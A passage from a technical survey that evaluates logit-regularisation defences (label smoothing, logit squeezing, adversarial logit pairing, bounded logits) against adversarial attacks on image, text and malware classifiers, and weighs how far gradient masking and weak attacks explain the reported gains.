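Label smoothing gave little protection against transferred attacks on CIFAR-100 either. In the following results from Summers and Dinneen, each row is a target model and each column is a source model attacked with 10-step PGD.

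| Target | Ordinary source | Label-smoothed source | Adversarially trained source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.3% | 31.7% | 50.1% |
| Label smoothing | 37.0% | 31.6% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training | 37.6% | 34.0% | 33.4% |

On CIFAR-100, smoothing added 3.7 points against attacks from an ordinary source, compared with 40 on CIFAR-10. This was only slightly less than the 4.3 points added by adversarial training. The attacks transferred less well on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary target kept more than half of its original accuracy, compared with less than a third on CIFAR-10. Any defence therefore had less room to help on CIFAR-100.

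### A possible effect of the number of classes

The same smoothing strength has a weaker effect on the logits when there are more classes. With α = 0.9 and ten classes, the true class gets a label of 0.19 and each wrong class 0.09, a ratio of about 2. With 100 classes the labels are 0.109 and 0.009, a ratio of about 12. The target logit gap is the logarithm of this ratio:

| Classes | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
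|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.94 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 4.51 | 2.40 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 6.80 | 4.62 | 2.49 |

At α = 0.9, the target gap is therefore 2.49 on CIFAR-100 and 0.75 on CIFAR-10. A gap of 2.49 on CIFAR-10 would require an α of about 0.47. A gap of 0.75 on CIFAR-100 would require an α of about 0.989, with labels of 0.021 for the true class and 0.010 for each of the others.

If accuracy under PGD depends on how small the gaps are, this could explain why label smoothing did worse on CIFAR-100. Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks gained accuracy under PGD as α rose towards 0.9. But CIFAR-100 is also a harder task, with fewer examples per class and 99 wrong classes for an attacker to target, and any of these differences could lower accuracy under attack. The number of classes can't by itself explain why two groups got 0.2% and 34.23% on the same dataset.

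Label smoothing should even look better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 if it defeats PGD by making the attack less focused. Heavy smoothing makes PGD on cross-entropy divide its weight among many wrong classes. At α = 0.9, a wrong class that has caught up with the true class gets 21% of the weight with ten classes and only 11% with 100. Training CIFAR-100 networks at several smoothing strengths up to 0.99 would be a simple test, but none of the three groups reports doing so.

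### SVHN

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographs of house-number digits in ten classes. With 604,388 training images, it has no shortage of examples. Summers and Dinneen trained an 8-layer network and allowed perturbations of 12 brightness steps, about 57% more than on CIFAR-10.

On SVHN, label smoothing kept 50.8% accuracy under FGSM, slightly more than adversarial training's 50.5%. PGD reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 15.1% at 5 steps, 4.4% at 10 and 1.3% at 20, while the adversarially trained network kept 47.3%, 39.6% and 38.0%. Label smoothing therefore failed under ordinary PGD, which testing with FGSM alone would not have shown.

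The smoothed network did have one clear advantage. It classified 97.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85.3% after adversarial training.

The SVHN result doesn't fit well with the explanation based on class counts, because SVHN has as many classes as CIFAR-10, where the same method kept 34.4% accuracy at 20 steps. The larger perturbation limit must account for some of the drop, but the accuracy of adversarial training was only about 7 points lower on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. Summers and Dinneen don't state the smoothing strength here either, so the target gaps may not have been equal.

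### MNIST

MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, also has ten classes. Its usual perturbation limit is 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

On this dataset, noise made the difference between no protection and a lot of apparent protection. Shafahi and colleagues trained label-smoothed networks without noise at α = 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95, and 40-step PGD reduced all three to 0.00%. At α = 0.2, they also varied the standard deviation of the noise:

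| Noise | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.00% | 15.59% | 55.50% | 70.97% | 76.86% | 76.81% | 74.28% | 66.34% |

On MNIST, no amount of noise gave more than 14% accuracy under the same attack without smoothing or squeezing. The best combination, α = 0.95 with noise of 0.3, reached 60.70% after 100,000 training iterations, 74.02% after 400,000 and 83.60% after two million, still below the 93.20% for adversarial training.

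Without noise, label smoothing also failed against attacks transferred from an ordinary network. Accuracy under transferred PGD was 29.33% at α = 0.2 and 19.81% at α = 0.95, so heavier smoothing didn't help. Fu and colleagues report 99.03% accuracy on MNIST with smoothing and 0% without it, but they attacked the network only with FGSM. Given the results on SVHN and for Shafahi and colleagues' networks, the 99.03% figure isn't evidence of protection against PGD.

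The results with noise survived ordinary PGD, but there is good reason to doubt them. Mosbach and colleagues trained a squeezed network with a penalty weight of 0.5 and noise of 0.5, and a 40-step attack left it with 70.6% accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues list the same two settings for one of their networks, which had 72.44% under a similar attack. Mosbach and colleagues went on to attack theirs much harder:

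| Training | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 200 larger steps | Same, with 10,000 restarts | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing with noise | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| Logit squeezing with noise | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

The larger steps were 50 brightness levels each, about 20 times the original size. With 10,000 restarts, the full attack takes up to two million gradient steps per image, far more than most researchers would think to use on a 28-by-28 image of a digit. A single run of SPSA would have made squeezing look moderately robust.

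The close match under the ordinary attack makes it likely that Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST networks trained with logit squeezing would fail in the same way. It is weaker evidence about their 83.60% result, which came from label smoothing, because Mosbach and colleagues didn't test that method. Shafahi and colleagues reported MNIST results only up to 40-step PGD.

Surprisingly, label smoothing needed noise to produce high PGD accuracy on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. The number of classes and the target gap can't explain the difference, because they are the same on both datasets at a given α. The perturbation limit is nearly ten times as large on MNIST, which gives PGD more room to move away from misleading gradients near the original image. If this is the reason, the networks smoothed without noise were fragile on both datasets, and PGD exposed this more easily on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 networks'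 collapse under stronger attacks is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it by using the same perturbation limit on both datasets.

### Tiny ImageNet

Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small images. Mosbach and colleagues trained 50-layer networks on it with light noise and allowed perturbations of 16 brightness steps. Their attacks were targeted: each pushed an image towards one wrong class chosen at random. This is harder than causing any error at all, so it makes the defence look stronger.

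| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps | PGD, 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing with noise | 48.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing with noise | 49.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

Squeezing gave a modest gain under the ten-step attack and almost none under the strongest one, where the network trained with squeezing classified eight of the 1,000 test images correctly (0.8%), compared with four for the ordinary network. Restarts hardly mattered, unlike on MNIST, because 400 larger steps from a single start had already removed most of the gain.

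### Text and Android malware

Attacks on text swap or misspell words, because they can't shift every input value slightly. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested label smoothing on six language datasets with two such attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger. Smoothing gave higher accuracy than no defence in all 34 combinations of dataset, network and attack that they report, by 0.2 to 14.8 points. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, it raised the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 6.59% to 12.25% under TextFooler and from 28.08% to 39.21% under TextBugger.

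Label smoothing also beat PGD-based adversarial training in both of these SST2 tests, where adversarial training scored 8.73% and 34.27%. This result is less impressive than it sounds because adversarial training for text usually perturbs the numerical vectors that represent words, and a perturbed vector need not correspond to any real word. Still, the gains were notably consistent, and smoothing added only about 10% to training time.

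It is uncertain whether these gains would survive stronger attacks. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that text models with badly calibrated confidence can appear robust because they mask gradients and disrupt the attacker's search. An attacker can undo the effect by rescaling the logits at test time. Wang and Lin ran both attacks at their default settings and report no such rescaling. However, Raina, Tan and colleagues attribute the problem to extreme confidence, and label smoothing reduces confidence, so their warning may apply less to label smoothing than to other defences.

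The strength of smoothing mattered in a test on Android malware. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) trained small networks to recognise malicious apps from about 1.46 million yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a particular permission. The attacker could see the network's confidence scores and change up to 25, 50 or 100 features. The table shows the share of malicious apps that each network still detected.

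| Training | False alarms on harmless apps | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.38% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Smoothing, λ = 0.2 | 0.46% | 77.4% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| Smoothing, λ = 0.4 | 0.78% | 79.3% | 16.4% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Adversarial training | 1.06% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 17.3% | 10.0% |

Mild smoothing added 5.3 points against attacks that made 25 changes, but almost nothing against those that made 100. Doubling λ to 0.4 removed most of the gain at 25 changes, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that high values reduced robustness. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the heaviest smoothing looked best under PGD. The smoothed networks also raised more false alarms, so some of the extra detections may come from a greater tendency to classify any app as malicious.

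Their method is only loosely comparable to standard label smoothing, because the softened labels come from another classifier, a random forest:

$$y_s = (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda f_s(x)$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $f_s(x)$ is the forest's estimate of the probability that app $x$ is malicious. An app's label barely changes if the forest is sure about it, but moves towards the wrong answer if the forest is wrong. The target gap therefore differs between apps, and heavy smoothing makes the network copy the forest's mistakes. That could explain why strong smoothing did harm here, and it would not apply to uniform smoothing.

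## What do these methods add to adversarial training?

Logit regularisation adds little to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, moderate label smoothing raised accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one percentage point and barely changed accuracy on unaltered images. Other methods gained 3 to 6 points under PGD, but more than half of that gain disappeared under a different kind of attack. Such small gains are also easy to confuse with the effects of ordinary training settings.

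### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues introduced adversarial logit pairing in the same paper as logit squeezing. In ordinary adversarial training, the network learns to give an image and its attacked version the same label. But the loss contains no information that these two images are more alike than any other two images of the same class. Adversarial logit pairing adds it by penalising the distance between their logits. For a batch of $m$ images $x_i$ with attacked versions $\tilde{x}_i$, the loss is

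$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\lVert z(x_i) - z(\tilde{x}_i)\big\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the adversarial training loss. Kannan and colleagues computed $J$ on a mixture of attacked and unaltered images, because they found that this worked better than using attacked images alone. The exact weight $\lambda$ mattered little on MNIST as long as it was between about 0.2 and 1.

The reported gains were modest on small datasets, where accuracy under PGD rose from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN. The ImageNet result drew more attention, because pairing raised accuracy from 3.9% with adversarial training alone to 27.9%. The attacks were targeted and limited to 16 brightness levels and ten iterations.

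### A hidden penalty on the logits

Summers and Dinneen suspected that much of the benefit came from smaller logits instead of better-matched ones. Writing $z$ for the logits of the unaltered image and $\tilde{z}$ for those of the attacked one, they expanded the squared distance:

$$\lVert z - \tilde{z}\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2\,z^T\tilde{z} + \lVert\tilde{z}\rVert^2$$

The first and last terms are squared-norm penalties of the kind used in logit squeezing, one for each image. Only the middle term pulls the two sets of logits together.

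The three terms cancel whenever the two sets of logits are identical, however large the logits are, so pairing penalises large logits only to the extent that the attack changes them. Suppose the earlier cat picture has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, and an attack changes them to 1, 1.5 and 0. The squared distance is 1.25. Halving all the logits cuts it to about 0.31, but the network still classifies the attacked picture as a dog. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking the logits, without making the network any harder to fool.

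Summers and Dinneen also looked at whether pairing raises or lowers each logit. An attack usually lowers the true class's logit and raises the others, and pairing reduces the difference by moving the logits of the attacked and unaltered images towards each other. The cross-entropy loss already raises the true class's logit and lowers the others on the attacked image, so the main new effect is on the unaltered image. There, pairing lowers the true class's logit and raises the wrong ones, which is similar to the effect of label smoothing.

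Their measurements on CIFAR-10 support this account. With an 18-layer ResNet, pairing reduced the variance of the logits on unaltered test images from 8.31 to 4.02. When they added logit squeezing to standard adversarial training without pairing, the best penalty weight gave slightly more than half of the improvement that pairing gave under 10-step PGD. Adding squeezing to a network that already used pairing lowered its accuracy at every weight they tried.

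Pairing improved accuracy by between 3 and 4 points under the 10-step attack, so squeezing, which accounts for half of that improvement, adds only about 2 points. The comparison also uses PGD, which can overestimate the robustness of networks with small logits.

### Combining the regularisers

If pairing mixes two effects, it should help to control them separately. Summers and Dinneen replaced the squared distance with

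$$h(z, \tilde{z}) + \beta\big(\lVert z\rVert^2 + \lVert\tilde{z}\rVert^2\big)$$

where $h$ makes the two sets of logits similar and $\beta$ sets the strength of the squeezing. For $h$ they used the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, which has only a mild effect on the size of the logits. This change improved accuracy under 10-step PGD by 1.9 points over the original pairing.

Their full method adds label smoothing with a strength of $s = 0.1$ and their own variant of mixup. The table compares the full method with the two simpler forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. All three networks were trained with cross-entropy on attacked images only.

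| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| With logit pairing | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined method | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

Unlike the network with label smoothing alone, all three networks keep almost the same accuracy when the attack goes from 20 to 1,000 steps. However, the combined method's advantage shrinks from 5.9 points under 1,000-step PGD to 2.5 under SPSA, and pairing's advantage shrinks from 3.1 to 0.7. An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as SPSA, should not normally beat 1,000 steps of one that does. Summers and Dinneen acknowledge that both methods are probably masking gradients in a way that PGD doesn't reveal, but they consider the remaining gain real.

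The remaining gain is uncertain. The SPSA evaluation used 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A gain of 0.7 points is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and a gain of 2.5 points is only suggestive. SPSA is also far from the strongest available attack, and the paper has no AutoAttack results.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images is easier to measure. With the combined method it was 7.3 points on CIFAR-10, more than the method gained under any of these attacks. On CIFAR-100 the method gained 3.0 points under 20-step PGD and lost 6.4 on unaltered images, and on SVHN it gained 1.4 and lost 1.7. Summers and Dinneen ran the two stronger attacks only on CIFAR-10, so the gains on the other datasets may also shrink under those attacks.

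### Pairing under stronger attacks

Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) challenged the ImageNet result for adversarial logit pairing in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, testing a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. With the released test code, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy considerably. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. When the attack aimed for a chosen wrong class, it produced that class 98.6% of the time, and the network classified only 0.6% of the images correctly. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

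In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said the 27.9% came from different networks, which they had not released. The test is therefore strong evidence against the published network's robustness, but only indirect evidence about the 27.9%.

Engstrom and colleagues point out that the pairing method they analyse departs from the min-max problem of standard adversarial training in two ways. Its loss includes cross-entropy on unaltered images, whereas the min-max problem uses only attacked ones. Its training attacks were also targeted, moving each image towards one chosen class instead of looking for the most harmful perturbation, which can leave the network exposed to errors in other directions. Plots showed that the loss surface around test images was sometimes bumpier than in an ordinary network. Attacks took more steps to converge but still succeeded.

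Mosbach and colleagues objected that the tested network had been trained with attacked images only in the pairing term, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training. They therefore trained networks with and without pairing for two kinds of adversarial training. One computed the cross-entropy loss on an equal mix of unaltered and attacked images, and the other used only attacked images. The table shows accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, with 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets. The limit was 16 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, so accuracy on those datasets is much lower than it would be at 8.

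| Dataset | Images for the cross-entropy loss | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | half attacked | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | all attacked | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | half attacked | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | all attacked | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | half attacked | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | all attacked | 16.3% | 16.5% |

On all three datasets, pairing helped when half of the training images were unaltered and did not clearly help when all were attacked. Pairing probably helps by making the network treat the unaltered half more like attacked images, which is unnecessary when every training image is attacked. This fits the results of Summers and Dinneen, who trained on attacked images only and found that almost all of the gain from pairing disappeared under the SPSA attack.

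Pairing without any other adversarial training gave inconsistent results. On CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7% accuracy under attack, the highest of the networks Mosbach and colleagues trained there, and it was 5.8 points more accurate on unaltered images than training on attacked images only. On Tiny ImageNet it kept 0.8%. A network that Kannan and colleagues had pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet with pairing did little better, with accuracy falling from 31.8% under ten-step PGD to 3.6% under a stronger attack. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that pairing may add some robustness, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. They left open whether the remaining gain was real or came from a distorted loss surface.

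### Putting a bound on the logits

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, tried a third way of keeping logits small. They placed a bounded function just before the softmax instead of changing the labels or penalising the logits.

An obvious candidate for bounding the logits is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. However, tanh doesn't bound its inputs. Since a larger input always gives a slightly larger output, training can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by pushing the inputs towards infinity. On CIFAR-10, networks with tanh had small logits but were still easy to fool when the inputs to tanh were large, which is further evidence that small logits alone don't make a network robust.

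The replacement, which they call the bounded logit function, has a peak at a finite input:

$$g(u) = 2\,\sigma(u)\big[1 + u\,(1-\sigma(u))\big] - 1, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The function rises to a peak of about 1.2 at $u = 2.4$, then falls back towards 1. It has a low of about −1.2 at $u = -2.4$. The network multiplies the output by a constant $\gamma$ to get the logit. With ordinary labels, the loss on a training image is lowest when the input for the true class is at the peak and all the others are at the low, so both the inputs and the logits have finite targets.

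The target logit gap is about $2.4\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, this equals the target gap of label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten classes. $\gamma$ has to stay fixed during training. When Kanai and colleagues let the network learn $\gamma$, both $\gamma$ and the logits grew, and robustness did not improve.

### The same regularisers with and without adversarial training

Kanai and colleagues then tested logit squeezing, label smoothing and the bounded function, both alone and with adversarial training. They attacked the models using Auto-PGD with five restarts at the 8/255 limit, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the targeted DLR loss.

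The regularisers failed without adversarial training. Under cross-entropy, the best ResNet-18 reached 3.8% accuracy and the best WideResNet 6.0%, both with the bounded function. Under the targeted loss, every method scored 0.0% on both networks. Kanai and colleagues tuned the strength of each regulariser separately for each attack, so better tuning would probably not have helped.

The same methods looked much better under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Without adversarial training, they kept between 20.1% and 38.4% accuracy. Kanai and colleagues took this as evidence that small logits do more than mask gradients. But the targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, so adversarial examples must have existed for essentially all of the images, and Square Attack must have missed many of them within its 5,000 queries. Kanai and colleagues concede that the regularisers alone are not robust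 enough against strong attacks, but still recommend them against weaker ones.

The next table shows the networks with adversarial training. For comparison, it also includes TRADES, which penalises differences between the output probabilities for unaltered and attacked images.

| Network | Loss for Auto-PGD | Adversarial training | With squeezing | With smoothing | With bounded function | TRADES |
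|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | cross-entropy | 48.6% | 50.8% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-18 | targeted DLR | 46.1% | 47.4% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 49.9% |
| WideResNet | cross-entropy | 53.1% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| WideResNet | targeted DLR | 51.6% | 51.4% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 53.8% |

The bounded function gained almost 3 points on both networks when the attack used cross-entropy. Under the targeted loss it gained 0.1 points on one and lost 0.6 on the other, so its apparent benefit came from the choice of attack. Label smoothing did better under the targeted loss, gaining 1.5 and 0.4 points. Squeezing gained 1.3 points on the smaller network and nothing on the larger one. TRADES beat all three regularisers under the targeted loss.

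Even these small gains may be overstated. Kanai and colleagues trained one network per setting and chose the best setting for each attack without a separate validation set. Plain adversarial training had no regularisation strength to tune, and the best of several runs will usually look slightly better than a single run even if the regulariser does nothing.

### Moderate label smoothing

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) provides a more controlled test. It examines label smoothing as one of many often overlooked training settings, keeping the others fixed. The attacks had a perturbation limit of 8/255. The PGD column gives the lowest accuracy over ten restarts of 1,000 steps each, using the margin loss.

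| Smoothing strength | ResNet-18, unaltered images | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, PGD | WideResNet, unaltered images | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.52% | 48.51% | 50.55% | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| 0.1 | 82.69% | 48.76% | 50.59% | 85.96% | 52.74% |
| 0.2 | 82.73% | 49.20% | 50.90% | 86.09% | 53.00% |
| 0.3 | 82.51% | 49.24% | 50.85% | 85.99% | 52.70% |
| 0.4 | 82.39% | 48.83% | 50.44% | 86.19% | 52.71% |

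At the best strengths, label smoothing raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 and 0.8 points. Under long PGD with the margin loss, the gain on ResNet-18 was only 0.35 points. Pang and colleagues recommend a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and warn that too much smoothing reduces robustness, but their evidence for the warning is weak. On ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.4 points between strengths of 0.3 and 0.4 but was still higher than without smoothing. On the WideResNet, it did not fall between those two strengths. Pang and colleagues tested no strength close to the 0.9 that Fu and colleagues used without adversarial training.

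Other training settings had a much larger effect. Raising weight decay, one of the most routine settings, which keeps the network's weights small, from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%, about seven times the gain from smoothing. Two studies that used different weight decay could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same regulariser. The gains from different changes also don't simply add up. When the WideResNet already used a smoother activation function, label smoothing added at most 0.3 points, and on a network twice as wide it added almost nothing.

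Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole gain. When Pang and colleagues trained a TRADES network five times, its accuracy under AutoAttack at this limit had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. But they do not report repeated runs for the smoothed networks.

They suggest that smoothing helps by calibrating the network's confidence. An adversarially trained network classifies only 80 to 85% of unaltered images correctly, so labels that assign 100% probability to one class train it to be more confident than its accuracy justifies.

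The target gaps suggest why the effect is so small. The target gap is 4.5 at a smoothing strength of 0.1 and 3.7 at 0.2. Adversarial training already keeps most gaps below five, according to Seguin and colleagues, so mild smoothing has little left to change for much of training. It may matter more towards the end, when the gaps on training images grow.

### Masked gradients during training

Smoothing can also interfere with adversarial training. The attack that generates the training images follows the network's gradients. If smoothing makes those gradients misleading, the network learns from images that are too easy to classify, and a similar attack at test time may fail for the same reason. The risk should be greatest in single-step adversarial training, where the attack has no later steps to correct its direction.

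Mild smoothing doesn't seem to mask gradients. Pang and colleagues added a smoothing strength of 0.1 to FastAT, a single-step method. Accuracy rose from 48.48% to 48.76% under 10-step PGD and from 44.06% to 44.50% under AutoAttack. The gain was larger under AutoAttack, whereas it should have been smaller if it came from masking. They still advise careful testing of any defence that uses label smoothing, because it could mask gradients.

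### Labels that distinguish between the wrong classes

Uniform smoothing gives every wrong class the same probability, even if a picture of a cat looks more like a dog than a truck. Adversarially trained networks make finer distinctions. Seguin and colleagues found that two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks agreed much more with each other than with an ordinary network on how to rank the classes for the same image. Across different images of the same class, rankings varied more in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. The adversarially trained networks' rankings therefore depend on the individual image, and a fixed label for each class can't reproduce them.

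The networks also differed in which images they were confident about. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images in each class by each network's confidence, then counted those whose rank differed between two networks by more than half the maximum possible. The share was 11.8% between an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one, but only 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. Uniform smoothing sets the same target confidence for every image, so it doesn't indicate which images should get more confidence either.

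Soft labels from an adversarially trained teacher can provide both kinds of information. Seguin and colleagues trained a student on such labels without attacked images, and it was less robust than the teacher. They cite earlier work that combined a teacher's outputs with attacked training images, in which the student matched or exceeded the teacher's robustness. This approach requires training a robust teacher first, so it loses the low computation that made label smoothing attractive.
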